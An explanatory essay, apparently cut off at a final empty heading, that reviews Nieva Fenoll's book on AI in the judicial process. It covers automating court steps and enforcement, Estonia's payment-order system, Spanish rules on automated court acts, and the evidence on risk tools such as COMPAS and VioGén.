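# Jordi Nieva Fenoll's "Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial" (2018): which judicial tasks AI can take on

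## The book, its six chapters and its view of how judges decide

Jordi Nieva Fenoll's *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* (2018) ("Artificial intelligence and the judicial process") is a 166-page legal monograph on which parts of a court's work artificial intelligence (AI) can take on. Nieva Fenoll holds a University of Barcelona chair in procedural law, the rules on how courts conduct cases. Marcial Pons published the book in its series "Proceso y Derecho". According to a chapter-by-chapter review with the same title as the book (Onfray Vivanco, 2019), Nieva Fenoll directed the series with Michele Taruffo, Eduardo Oteiza and Daniel Mitidiero.

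Lawyers had written little on the subject when the book appeared. A follow-up article with the same title, Nieva-Fenoll's *Inteligencia artificial y proceso judicial* (2022), counts the book among the first studies in the field (the author now hyphenates his surname). An Italian translation, *Intelligenza artificiale e processo*, was published in Turin in 2019 with a preface by Paolo Comoglio, whose work on technology and evidence Nieva Fenoll cites when he defines an algorithm. In Brazil, Elie Pierre Eid's translation is now in a revised second edition, Nieva-Fenoll's *Inteligência Artificial e Processo Judicial* (2025), which had its third printing in May 2025. This edition keeps the same six chapters under nearly the same headings, none of which mentions the text-generating systems that have become common since 2018.

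| Chapter | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| I | 19–42 | AI in court proceedings: what it is, its uses and limits, decisions a machine could take |
| II | 43–60 | The psychology of judicial decisions |
| III | 61–78 | Interim measures: orders that a court makes before the final judgment, such as freezing assets or holding a suspect in custody |
| IV | 79–98 | Weighing evidence from witnesses, documents and experts |
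| V | 99–126 | The judgment: reasoning on facts and law, judicial independence |
| VI | 127–154 | Human rights: the impartial judge, the defence, privacy and the presumption of innocence |

Chapters III to V roughly follow the order of a lawsuit. About nine of the eighteen pages on interim measures deal with the risk that a suspect will reoffend, because courts were already using software such as COMPAS, an American program that scores that risk.

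Nieva Fenoll wrote no concluding chapter (the bibliography follows chapter VI, on page 155), so he never brings his answers for each task together in one place. He states his overall position in the Introduction, and in chapters V and VI he applies it to the judgment itself and to the rights of the parties.

### The thesis in the Introduction

Nieva Fenoll presents the book as a study of procedural law and its unavoidable dealings with AI, rather than of AI itself. Earlier writers on the topic were mostly enthusiasts or sceptics, and in his view neither group did much to weigh AI's advantages against its drawbacks. He leans towards the enthusiasts on one point, because he thinks it is usually a mistake to call something technically impossible when science sooner or later proves otherwise. But he accepts that some things are out of reach, and he wants lawyers to know which, so that they do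 not ask AI for them.

Much of the Introduction presents AI as ordinary. Lawyers already use spell-checkers and case-law databases, and online shops predict which book they will want next. Doctors once relied on their "clinical eye" and sports coaches on their experience, but now doctors cannot work without tests and coaches have statistics. Nieva Fenoll expects a similar change for judges, and also for lawyers, mainly in the routine matters that make up most of their work. He also sees drawbacks. People who own calculators may forget how to multiply, and he thinks it has never been so easy to lead a population towards a choice while people feel perfectly free.

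Nieva Fenoll's thesis is that AI "does not give judgments, at least not usually", a sentence that Onfray Vivanco also picks out; it only helps people to give them. Two other passages in the Introduction depart from this hedge in opposite directions. In one, Nieva Fenoll forecasts that courts may at first have a human check the machine's work, but that "a moment will come" when people rely on AI totally and the system runs by itself, even changing how it works when something goes wrong. In the other, a few lines after the hedge, he insists that AI does not condemn anyone, that it cannot, "and so should not do it". He admits that these words are enigmatic and promises to explain them in the rest of the book.

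The passages are consistent if total reliance concerns routine output and "cannot" concerns the mental work of judging. Chapter I supports that reading, since Nieva Fenoll separates the two kinds of work there. The reading still leaves a gap, because if a system one day produces decisions that nobody checks, the losing party will in practice have received a judgment from a machine, whatever one calls the process inside it. The step from "cannot" to "should not" is also odd, because there is no need to forbid something impossible. A case against machine judges needs grounds that would hold even if machines were good at judging, and Nieva Fenoll looks for those in the human rights discussed in chapter VI.

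### Imitated thought, and two kinds of court work

Nieva Fenoll acknowledges at the start of chapter I that there is no full agreement on what "artificial intelligence" means. He takes it to mean that machines to some extent "think", or rather imitate human thought. Human thought relies on learning and on generalizations, the rough rules people use for everyday decisions. Machines can apply such rules too, for example by switching on the lamps when they detect darkness, because people can't see without light, or by keeping a car from starting when they detect alcohol, because drinking makes driving dangerous.

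Nieva Fenoll uses the book's central term, "algorithm", to mean the operating scheme in which a machine stores all its options for a decision, according to the data it processes. His example starts from "I am hungry" and branches on whether the person has money. Someone with money can buy food, or save the money and fast, while someone without it can fast or steal food. Real schemes have many more branches, but he expects them to still include the most frequent options.

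The tree lists options without choosing between them. A person has to add the judgment that theft is worse than fasting, and for a court it matters a good deal who that person is. The tree also fits software whose branches a programmer writes down much better than it fits artificial neural networks. A lawyer could read the written branches and object to them, but neural networks adjust themselves to examples and have no such list. Nieva Fenoll mentions them as the means by which a machine can pretend to learn.

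Nieva Fenoll denies that machines learn in the full sense, which he defines as taking something in, making it one's own and creating new ideas from it. He finds it hard to see how a machine could do this across many different tasks without depending on a fixed stock of data and combinations. Creativity is more than combination or imitation, he writes, even if most people's behaviour sometimes suggests otherwise. Four years later he still held that AI always relies on the data it has, while people can improvise. His argument depends on his definition of learning, not on any test of what machines produce. A program could write an original and persuasive judgment and still not meet the definition, so the argument is of little help to a court that needs to know which tasks a machine can perform.

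Nieva Fenoll's distinction between case processing and judging is more useful for the rest of the book. Case processing is the clerical side of a lawsuit, such as filings, notices and deadlines, and he includes the search for statutes and precedents in it. Judging is the mental activity of reaching the decision. He thinks the two are confused because lawyers do not know what AI offers and AI specialists do not know how judges reach decisions. The specialists therefore concentrate on the work of the court office, which they can see from outside, or on looking things up, the most mechanical part of deciding. He sees no great difficulty in having a machine handle case processing. Judging holds "more unknowns", though in the passage that Onfray Vivanco quotes he declines to call it wholly closed to AI.

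Like Nieva Fenoll, Parrón Baldoni (2026), in *Heurísticos, sesgos y algoritmos*, criticises developers for concentrating on the outward and routine side of court work, but holds that a judge's interpretation of the law cannot be automated at all, since it depends on context, argument and values. Nieva Fenoll does not rule out automation, so he has to go through the mental work of judging and say where a machine could help. He starts with how judges think now.

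### Four shortcuts in the courtroom

Nieva Fenoll opens Chapter II by arguing that people ought to be efficient and consistent but are not, whereas machines do not get tired, distracted or bored (p. 43, quoted in Tavares (2021), *Vieses implícitos e técnicas de automação decisória*). This applies to judges too. He already remarks in the Introduction that on many occasions a judge is "much more mechanical than a machine", and in Chapter II he adds the working conditions behind this. In Parrón Baldoni's paraphrase, many judges settle most of their cases with reasoning that they prepared earlier and now barely adapt. They have limited time for each file and write few judgments from scratch. As the caseload grows, judges work more mechanically and become more exposed to heuristics.

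A heuristic is a mental shortcut for deciding quickly. Nieva Fenoll calls it "a kind of general guideline" and considers it essentially fairly intuitive statistics. He takes the idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed from the 1970s onwards that people facing uncertainty rely on a few shortcuts. These mostly work well but fail in predictable ways. Nieva Fenoll discusses four of them.

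**Representativeness** is judging by resemblance to a type. In an experiment that Tavares recounts, Tversky and Kahneman showed people short personality sketches of individuals from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and others that only 30 were. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same odds that a given person was an engineer, because they went by the stereotype and ignored the proportions. In court the type may be the dishonest litigant or the dangerous defendant. Citing page 48 of the book, Tavares says that a party's record, conduct and even ethnicity can sway a judge in this way. Tavares thinks it possible to program an application without this prejudice, since a sentencing tool could disregard ethnicity. That seems insufficient, because an address or a count of earlier arrests can carry much of the same information.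 A tool trained on old judgments can also reproduce the prejudice of the judges who wrote them, a danger that Tavares recognises.

**Availability** makes people overrate whatever comes easily to mind, which is why many fear flying more than driving. Nieva Fenoll's example (p. 49) is a judge who refuses an interim measure, sees harm follow or the suspect reoffend, and then perceives a greater risk in the next similar case. Nieva-Fenoll (2025) gives a harsher version in *Los sesgos cognitivos y la prueba*, a later article on bias in weighing evidence. A judge releases a suspect from a vulnerable group, and the suspect kills someone. That judge and many colleagues then order custody more often in comparable cases, so innocent people await trial in prison.

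A machine has its clearest advantage over judges on this heuristic, because it retrieves dramatic cases no more easily than dull ones. On page 50 Nieva Fenoll writes that an AI application "could be free" of emotional biases of this kind. He is right to say "could", because a program whose training data contained a run of custody orders issued in panic would reproduce their bias, even though it has no emotions.

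Anchoring and adjustment is less favourable to the machine. People start from an initial value and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman had participants spin a wheel for a random number and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. A group with a low number answered 25% on average, and a group with a higher number answered 45%. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack later asked legal professionals to pass sentence in a similar experiment. Tavares reports that participants who saw a higher figure beforehand gave markedly heavier sentences, even when they had produced the prosecutor's demand themselves by throwing dice. This is firmer evidence about courts than the examples for availability, which are plausible stories rather than measurements.

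Nieva Fenoll uses "anchor" more broadly than the experimenters did. For him it is a first opinion and need not be a number, so he treats confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, under the same heading. In the 2025 article, he describes a judge who forms an early picture of what happened, adjusts each new piece of evidence until it fits, and is about as hard to persuade otherwise as a voter is to win over to the rival party.

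A well-built program would at least take every item of evidence into account. But a program with a faulty algorithm will return the same wrong answer every time, a point Tavares develops in discussing page 51. Onfray Vivanco also reads the chapter as saying that people have a better chance of correcting this kind of error than machines. A stubborn judge may still be persuaded by a good argument, and an appeal court can disagree, but neither could happen if every court used the same faulty program.

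**Affect**, the last of the four, is the influence of feelings that someone's speech or appearance provokes. Nieva-Fenoll's later examples are a witness who talks much as the judge does, dresses in a way the judge finds elegant, or has a pleasant smile. The judge warms to that person but keeps a distance from someone who describes a misfortune that could also happen to the judge. Lawyers' speeches appeal to the same feelings. Software that receives only a transcript has no information about smiles or clothes. But the transcript does preserve the manner of speaking, and a program trained on human decisions may have learned to favor it.

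### Emotions, statistics and prediction

In 2018 Nieva Fenoll did not want to remove emotion from the courtroom. In chapter I he treats affection, hatred, fear and other emotions as survival mechanisms that draw people towards what looks good and away from what looks bad. A machine that sorted circumstances into positive and negative would act in much the same way, only more coldly. According to Onfray Vivanco, he suggests in chapter II that an AI tool could develop a degree of empathy, rejecting decisions that might harm society as a whole and carrying out those it classed as showing solidarity. This would be a strange empathy, since it is directed at society rather than at the accused, and somebody would first have to decide what harms society.

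His reason for keeping emotion becomes clearer in the pages on the misuse of statistics, where he argues that judging goes beyond numbers. It combines knowledge, the framing and testing of hypotheses, heuristics, and emotions that "round off" the justice of the particular case. The chapter treats heuristics and emotions first as sources of error and then as ingredients of sound judgment. A tool that removed them would remove some of the error and some of the sound judgment, and it is not obvious how anyone would separate the two. Nieva-Fenoll has since become much less forgiving. In the 2025 article he treats judges' "experience" as a euphemism for intuition, which he wants to keep out of the weighing of evidence.

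The chapter closes with the question of whether judges are predictable. Nieva Fenoll reviews the factors that the American judge and scholar Richard Posner collected to explain judicial behaviour, including attachment to the letter of the law, ideology, the expected reaction of other branches of government, the make-up of the panel and its members' dislike of dissent. These factors help to predict what judges will do, but not with certainty. Onfray Vivanco quotes him as writing that judges are almost like the economy, in that one can explain their behaviour afterwards but not so easily foresee it. He still accepts that forecasts are feasible.

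That seems inconsistent with the description of judges as more mechanical than machines, since mechanical behaviour should be easy to predict. The explanation is probably that some cases are more routine than others. When a judge reuses earlier reasoning, past judgments are a good guide to the next one. In a less routine case, the outcome may depend on which earlier defendant the judge happens to remember, or whose version the judge heard first, and a database of past judgments will seldom include either.

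## Routine steps the book would hand to machines

Nieva Fenoll ends chapter I with the decisions he thinks could be automated. Onfray Vivanco lists them as mostly procedural steps, along with the admission of evidence in civil cases, appeals under certiorari (where a high court chooses which appeals to hear) and enforcement (making a losing party comply with a judgment). In chapter V, Nieva Fenoll adds three checks for overlap between lawsuits.

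Nieva Fenoll does not want mechanisation in these areas to lead to a fully automatic court, and an example in chapter I suggests why. Facebook's software once censored the famous photograph of a Vietnamese girl running from a napalm attack because she was naked. The rule against nudity was reasonable for most pictures but wrong for this one. A court that automates a routine step needs some way to notice such exceptions.

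### From filing to appeal

Case processing is the easiest task on the list to hand to a machine. A program can check whether a claim form is complete, whether a lawyer has authority to act and when a deadline expires, since these depend on dates and documents in the file. Notice is the weak point, because a deadline should run only if the papers reached the right person, and a register may hold an old address. In his 2022 article, Nieva-Fenoll also wants to simplify, and in many cases abolish, the rules that tie a lawsuit to a particular place. If most cases run online and in writing, any court in the country can take them, and the courts with the lightest workload can take more.

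Early in a lawsuit, a court checks whether the case overlaps with others. It has to know whether the matter has already been finally decided and so can't be tried again (res judicata), whether the same dispute is pending elsewhere, and whether related cases should be joined and heard together. According to Onfray Vivanco, Nieva Fenoll considers these checks suitable for a machine because they consist of comparing information and are usually not too complex. He is more confident in a later blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights in the Judicial Process*, where he expects huge cross-referenced databases to reduce the problem to a minimum, although he admits that lawyers have rarely found such cases easy to identify.

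Finding the same parties in two files is simple, but deciding whether the dispute is the same is harder, and similar wording can mislead. A landlord's claims for the March rent and the April rent may be identical except for one word, yet they concern different debts. A buyer who loses a case over a faulty car and sues again on a new legal ground may file a very different text about a dispute that is already closed. A false match is worse than a missed duplicate, because it denies someone a trial, while a missed duplicate makes the court hold a second one. The program should therefore flag possible matches and leave the ruling to a judge. When cases might be joined, software can likewise find three hundred passengers from one cancelled flight, but a judge has to decide whether a joint hearing would save time.

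Before a civil trial, the judge decides which documents, witnesses and expert reports to admit, mainly by whether they are relevant. A program could match each item against the facts that the parties dispute. If the defendant admits signing the contract, for example, a handwriting expert's report on the signature is irrelevant. This works when the pleadings state clearly what each side denies, and less well when an item matters only indirectly, like a phone bill that places a witness in another town. Refusing such an item can decide the case, which is presumably why Nieva Fenoll lists this task only for civil proceedings. In a criminal trial, the accused might lose the means of defence. It would be safer to let the program admit evidence by itself but send every proposed refusal to a judge.

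Certiorari is the most surprising entry, because a high court uses it to exercise discretion. The argument for automating it is that many appeals raise questions the court has already answered, and a program can compare each appeal with earlier rulings. Nieva Fenoll would have the judges concentrate on what is new. But an appeal that asks the court to abandon a precedent closely resembles the appeals the court rejected under that precedent. A filter based on similarity would discard it, so judges need to see at least every appeal that openly asks for a change in the law. The entry covers deciding these appeals as well as selecting them. Automating the decision is defensible only where the court does not want to reconsider its precedent, and only the judges know whether they want to.

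### Enforcement, with an illustration

Nieva Fenoll's most concrete argument for automation concerns enforcement. He would put all the rules on what creditors cannot seize, and all the assets a court can turn into money, into a single algorithm. He expects enforcement to become much less complex once everyone's assets are properly classified in public and private registers, including those of banks. In the process he described in 2022, the program searches the databases for the debtor's property and picks the asset that is easiest to sell, combining the greatest benefit for the creditor with the least harm to the debtor. He thinks it absurd to make someone destitute unnecessarily.

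Those two aims can conflict. A debtor's van may be the easiest thing to sell but also their only means of earning a living. The program then needs a rule, which no register contains, for how much harm to the debtor a faster payment justifies.

Wages show how far calculation can go. The following example is an illustration and does not come from the book. Article 607 of Spain's Civil Procedure Act protects wages up to the legal minimum wage. Creditors can take 30% of the slice between one and two minimum wages, then 50%, 60% and 75% of the next three slices, and 90% of anything above five minimum wages. With a minimum wage of €1,200 a month, a round figure near the one for 2026, a debtor who takes home €3,000 would lose €660:

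| Part of the monthly wage | Share seized | Amount seized |
|---|---|---|
| First €1,200 | 0% | €0 |
| €1,200 to €2,400 | 30% | €360 |
| €2,400 to €3,000 | 50% | €300 |
| Total | | €660 |

A spreadsheet can do this without AI. But article 607 also allows the *letrado de la Administración de Justicia*, the legally trained official who runs the court office, to reduce the first four rates by 10 to 15 per cent because of the debtor's family burdens. A program could count the debtor's children in a civil register, but it could not find there whether the debtor also supports a sick brother, or whether that merits a reduction of 10 per cent, 15 per cent or nothing.

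The size of the reduction also depends on how one reads "per cent". The seizure falls to between €561 and €594 if the term means a proportion of each rate, or to between €390 and €480 if it means percentage points. A programmer would have to choose one reading, which would apply to every debtor in the country. The bands do not apply to unpaid maintenance for a spouse or child, because the court fixes the amount in those cases.

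In an article first published in 2023, Nieva Fenoll (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y justicia*, says where automatic enforcement should stop. His main example is a third party who claims to own the seized asset. He thinks software can largely handle spouses' jointly owned property and charges in the land register, but the debtor or the system could raise an alert, which would pause the procedure until a judge intervenes.

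### The halt of 2022 and the ten-day lawsuit

By 2022 Nieva-Fenoll thought little of this had happened. Courts were struggling to automate procedures, he said, and nobody was applying AI even to civil enforcement, which he considers simple in the great majority of cases. He blamed poorly directed investment and said lawyers and programmers struggle to understand each other. He also thought the technology itself had stalled, perhaps because algorithms are hard to build and train, and perhaps because companies cared more about collecting data to sell. The one clear success he found was software, used mainly in large law firms, that selects case law and proposes arguments.

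This diagnosis aged badly on technology, because the article appeared in May 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. He had allowed for this, writing that his warnings were meant for when progress sped up again. His view that courts are slow to adopt technology has held up better.

Nieva-Fenoll would start with cases that nobody contests. Most claims in Spain's *procedimiento monitorio*, a fast procedure for documented debts, follow one pattern, as do many evictions. The claimant files the usual papers, the defendant does not answer, and the result is predictable. Court staff already process these cases with standard forms. He would let software handle them from start to finish, with much shorter legal deadlines and simple reply forms for defendants. He thinks cases that now take months or years could finish in about ten days. Debtors could then no longer count on slow courts to delay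 payment.

Nieva Fenoll imagines an app in which the creditor enters the debtor's name and the amount, uploads a document proving the debt, and receives a payment order. If the debtor objects, an ordinary lawsuit begins, and a debtor who loses it may face a penalty. A similar platform could grant an uncontested divorce, calculate the maintenance and start dividing the property, leaving the courts to adjust the details afterwards. He concedes that lawyers would lose work, and that some would deliberately file unusual documents to force a case out of automatic processing.

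The proposal relies heavily on the debtor's silence. A debtor may fail to answer because the debt is real, but also because the letter went to an old address or was hard to understand. The threat of a penalty could also deter people with a good defence from responding. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish case about this procedure, the EU's Court of Justice held that national law must allow the court to examine on its own initiative whether a contract term is unfair, even if the consumer has not objected. Deciding whether a contract's interest rate is abusive goes beyond the clerical work of checking that the contract is attached.

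In 2022 Nieva Fenoll accepted automated judging only for "truly repetitive" cases and called this an ethical limit. A year later he wrote more bluntly that in simple cases the machine's replacement of the judge "will be practically total". He adds that court staff have been replacing judges in these cases for decades, often handling everything, including the judgment. He expects software only to make this practice visible and to make fewer mistakes. He wants parliament to list precisely which procedures may work this way and which never may. Alerts would identify cases that turned out to be different, and a judge could halt them.

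The 2018 thesis that AI does not "usually" give judgments allows this, since the replacement covers only repetitive cases, but those are a large part of what courts do. The safeguard is also difficult to apply in practice. If judges have to read every file to find the unusual one, they save little time. If they wait for an alert, they depend on the same program to recognise a case that does not fit its pattern, which may be its hardest task. A debtor's objection is a more reliable signal, but only if the debtor knows there is something to object to.

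### Estonia's robot judge

Both Onfray Vivanco and Nieva-Fenoll use Estonia as a working example. Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*, reported that the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to help design a "robot judge" for disputes under €7,000. Onfray Vivanco describes a project that lets a machine decide such cases, with an appeal to human judges. In 2022 Nieva-Fenoll called the experience "somewhat disappointing" because it covered only small claims and could not handle cases outside the general pattern.

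There was no such experience. In February 2022, three months before his article appeared, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the original *Wired* story misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry said that it was not developing an AI judge for small claims or any other court procedure, and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition" to have one.

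Estonia had a plan to automate its national payment-order procedure, the counterpart to the *monitorio*. One department of one courthouse handled these orders, which made up about half of all civil cases. Court officials ran the procedure with software that already tracked deadlines and generated and sent documents. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the current version as semi-automated. The procedure covers claims up to €8,000, and the system issues orders from the information the parties supply. Creditors can enforce these orders like judgments. People still check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor properly received the papers. However, the official description includes no express notice to the parties that a computer largely produced the first decision.

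The real Estonian system supports Nieva Fenoll's list better than the imaginary one did. It shows that a country doesn't need a machine that weighs arguments to automate much of a simple procedure that accounts for half its civil cases. The two checks that Estonia leaves to people suggest where his ten-day procedure would most need human checks, since a debtor who never received the claim cannot oppose it.

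### What Spanish law allows

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023, of 19 December 2023, set specific rules for automated court acts. Article 56 lets a suitably programmed system carry out procedural steps and simple decisions without human involvement, provided they require no legal interpretation. Its examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies, checking that a representative has authority and declaring a judgment final. Article 57 covers assisted acts, in which a system drafts all or part of a decision. The draft has no effect until the competent judge or official validates it.

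Whether article 56 allows AI at all is disputed. Julià-Pijoan (2026), in *Una cartografía de las actuaciones procesales automatizadas*, argues that it covers only software that follows fixed rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". The phrase "suitably programmed" comes from a 2007 law, older than today's AI, and the decree requires every automated act to be traceable and open to justification, which is difficult for systems that learn from data. On this reading, the most automatic court acts would also fall outside the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. By contrast, in the preamble to its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, which governs Spain's judges, reads article 35 of the same decree as also providing for the use of AI techniques to produce automated acts. Julià-Pijoan's reading fits the wording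 of article 56 better, but the question is not settled.

Where fixed rules apply, Julià-Pijoan would automate almost as much as Nieva-Fenoll. He thinks software could check the opening requirements of payment-order claims, evictions for unpaid rent and divorces by agreement, because each requirement is either met or not. Filing a debt claim, admitting it and demanding payment could then become a single operation. He leaves the assessment of evidence out of this check, and for consumer debts the examination of unfair terms would also have to stay out.

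The judicial council's instruction, in force since 30 January 2026, sets a firmer limit on AI. Judges may not use it to replace, automate or delegate their decisions, the assessment of facts or evidence, or the interpretation and application of the law. They may use an AI draft only if they asked for it, it comes from a system that the justice authorities or the council provide, and they have personally reviewed all of it. Authorities are already developing tools to draft judgments, including one for the commercial courts.

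Spanish law therefore allows machines only to assist with much of Nieva Fenoll's list. The clerical steps and the arithmetic of a wage seizure fall under article 56. A program may search for earlier lawsuits or sort appeals, but a judge has to rule on res judicata and the relevance of evidence because those rulings require interpretation. The near-total replacement he accepted in 2023 would need a different law for any decision that involves more than checking fixed requirements.

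The systems Spain actually runs are more modest still. Periódico Avenida (2025) reported that the Madrid region had 17 software robots in administrative work, and that one of four programs launched that January had helped a court clear its 2024 backlog of costs assessments in a month. According to El Cronista, the justice ministry's robots cancel criminal records and have helped cut the wait for Spanish nationality from as much as five years to less than one. Both are administrative procedures rather than lawsuits. A presentation by Spain's Ministerio de Justicia (2023) described ongoing work on payment orders, in which AI would sort the documents that creditors file. In 2026 Julià-Pijoan still listed payment orders among the procedures the ministry was working to automate.

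## Forecasting risk and weighing evidence with a machine's advice

A judge who freezes a company's accounts or keeps a suspect in custody before trial has to guess what somebody will do next. According to Onfray Vivanco, Nieva Fenoll argues in chapter III that forecasting a litigant's tendencies is hardly a legal task, so judges are usually unprepared for it. They learn when the law allows custody, but not how often suspects with steady jobs flee. Pérez Chávez (2021), whose thesis *Inteligencia Artificial y la prueba del periculum libertatis* Nieva Fenoll supervised, adds that judges often issue poorly reasoned orders because the law gives them little time to make these forecasts. Nieva Fenoll thinks statistics and AI could help judges assess risk, although the risk also depends on factors these tools don't measure.

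### Money, evidence and flight

In civil cases, the danger is that the defendant will not pay or will move assets out of reach. A program could search the registers that Nieva Fenoll wants to use for enforcement, and find earlier defaults or a house sold to a cousin the week after the claim arrived. His Spanish heading covers both non-payment and evasion, while the Italian edition, *Intelligenza artificiale e processo*, has only "insolvency". Banks already estimate the risk of insolvency when they lend, and have millions of loans to learn from. But evasion involves intent, which a poor debtor may not have, so a court that froze accounts on a credit score alone would often burden people who were hiding nothing.

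The obstacle to forecasting whether a suspect will destroy evidence is a shortage of data. Pérez Chávez, citing page 65 of the book, says there are few precedents, in her view too few to weight the relevant factors properly. Judges consider whether the suspect has already obstructed the investigation, belongs to a criminal organisation or could still reach fresh evidence. The risk also fades as the police secure the evidence, so a score from the first week may be useless by the third month. Someone who destroys evidence successfully may also leave no trace of having done so, so the program's training data would come mostly from those who failed.

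Predicting flight looks more promising, since Spanish law already lists what judges should consider: the nature of the offence, the likely sentence, the suspect's family, work and finances, and how soon the trial will begin. Pérez Chávez suggests that an algorithm could learn from earlier cases how much weight judges gave each factor. But it would then learn what makes judges fear flight, which may not be why suspects actually flee. Courts find out who absconds only among the suspects they release. If judges detain nearly every foreigner without a fixed address, the records contain little about how many would have come to trial if released. The weights must also change as custody continues. In 1996 Spain's Constitutional Court accepted that the offence and the likely sentence might justify custody at first, but required judges to consider personal circumstances when they prolong it.

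Developers have built more software for the fourth risk, reoffending, than for any of the others. Prisons also use such forecasts when they decide on leave or parole. Pérez Chávez reports that Nieva Fenoll (p. 67) objects to treating defendants and convicts alike, because nobody has yet proved that a defendant committed an offence. Applying the word "reoffending" to a defendant therefore presumes guilt before the trial has decided it.

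### COMPAS and the Loomis case

COMPAS, from the American company Northpointe, is Nieva Fenoll's main example. Its questionnaire has 137 items, including earlier arrests, gang membership, prison discipline and use of drugs and alcohol. Nieva-Fenoll (2022), in *Technology and fundamental rights in the judicial process*, also objects to variables such as social environment and political opinions. The questionnaire and a user guide are public, but the company keeps secret how it turns the answers into a score, citing intellectual property.

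The number 137 is somewhat misleading. In 2018 the company, by then called Equivant, said that most of the items are for planning treatment and supervision, and that its risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the formula may be quite simple, and keeping it secret is harder to justify because a defendant could easily understand an explanation of it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin heard a challenge to that secrecy. Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to his high COMPAS scores and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest a secret calculation, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took account of his sex.

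The court upheld the sentence but set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. They must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The report that contains the score must warn that the method is secret, that the score rests on group data, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it overstates the risk of minority offenders.

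In the summary that Onfray Vivanco quotes, COMPAS is acceptable as one more element alongside other evidence. This description is loose because Loomis had pleaded guilty and the score was never used to prove what he did. The ruling therefore gives little support for using such scores on people awaiting trial, the subject of chapter III. The warnings also give a judge limited help, since the judge learns that the number may be wrong but not in which direction or by how much. Nieva-Fenoll objects that whoever designs the algorithm may in effect be making the judgment, a problem he thinks *Loomis* did not address.

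### What the error rates show

The evidence available when the book appeared came mainly from Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and compared them with county records of new offences over the next two years. Its main analysis covered more than 7,000 people and counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These predictions were right 61% of the time overall. Only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent offence went on to commit one.

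| ProPublica's results | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows, where the errors harm black defendants and favour white ones. Northpointe replied with the last row: a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both were reading the data correctly. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed why the measures conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of people with high scores who do so, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of harmless people who receive a high score is then

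*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are equal for two groups but *p* is not, this share has to differ. Unless prediction is perfect, both programs and judges therefore have to choose who should bear the mistakes, and in COMPAS a private company made that choice. The records also contain only offences that came to official notice, so heavier policing of black neighbourhoods would raise *p* there even if behaviour were the same.

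Nieva-Fenoll is less cautious in 2022. He calls COMPAS "undoubtedly racist" and suspects that its makers targeted certain populations on purpose. For the result he calls "scandalous", he cites a *Washington Post* article by four researchers, but its headline ends "It's actually not that clear". The error rates are good evidence of unequal harm, but they are not evidence of intent.

He also writes that COMPAS is no more accurate than a human being, a claim based on a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018). They recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants, including age, sex, charge and criminal record but not race. The participants' pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. Leaving out race did not remove the racial disparity.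 Participants wrongly expected 37% of the black defendants who did not reoffend to do so, compared with 27% of the white defendants who did not.

However, the participants were not deciding real cases, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. Judges rarely get such feedback. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 without feedback, people did worse than the algorithm, particularly on violent crime. So the 2018 result is a good reason not to pay for a secret formula when a simple public one is good enough, but it gives little support for going back to judges' instinct.

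### Spanish tools and the limits of advice

Nieva-Fenoll regards RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009, as less controversial than COMPAS. Staff score prisoners on factors such as criminal history, addiction and family support, and the results inform decisions on leave and release. A 2024 audit by the organisation Eticas found that most prisoners did not know about the system and that many staff distrusted it. RisCanvi assesses convicts, so under the distinction on page 67 a court could not simply apply it to suspects.

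VioGén is a better test of the idea that a machine can advise while people decide. Spanish police have used it since 2007 in cases of violence against women by a partner or former partner. According to Pérez Chávez, an officer first filled in a 39-item form, and the program returned one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". The officer could raise the level but not lower it. A later 43-item form tracked how the danger developed.

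In 2016 a woman asked for a protection order against her husband, and the VioGén program rated her risk "not appreciated". A court refused the order the same day, and he later killed her. In 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, held the state liable. The rating was formally only advice, but in Pérez Chávez's account the judge and the prosecutor merely followed it, despite other information in the case that indicated more danger. A 2022 Eticas audit found that officers left the automatic rating unchanged in about 95% of cases.

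*The New York Times* reported in 2024 on 98 women who were killed after a VioGén assessment, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk. These figures show how dangerous it is to read a low rating as a reason to do nothing. They don't measure the program's accuracy, since most women receive low ratings and those with high ones get more protection. VioGén 2, which replaced the system in 2025, dropped the misleading "not appreciated" level, but police and judges can still rely too much on a "low" rating.

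### A tendency is not an act

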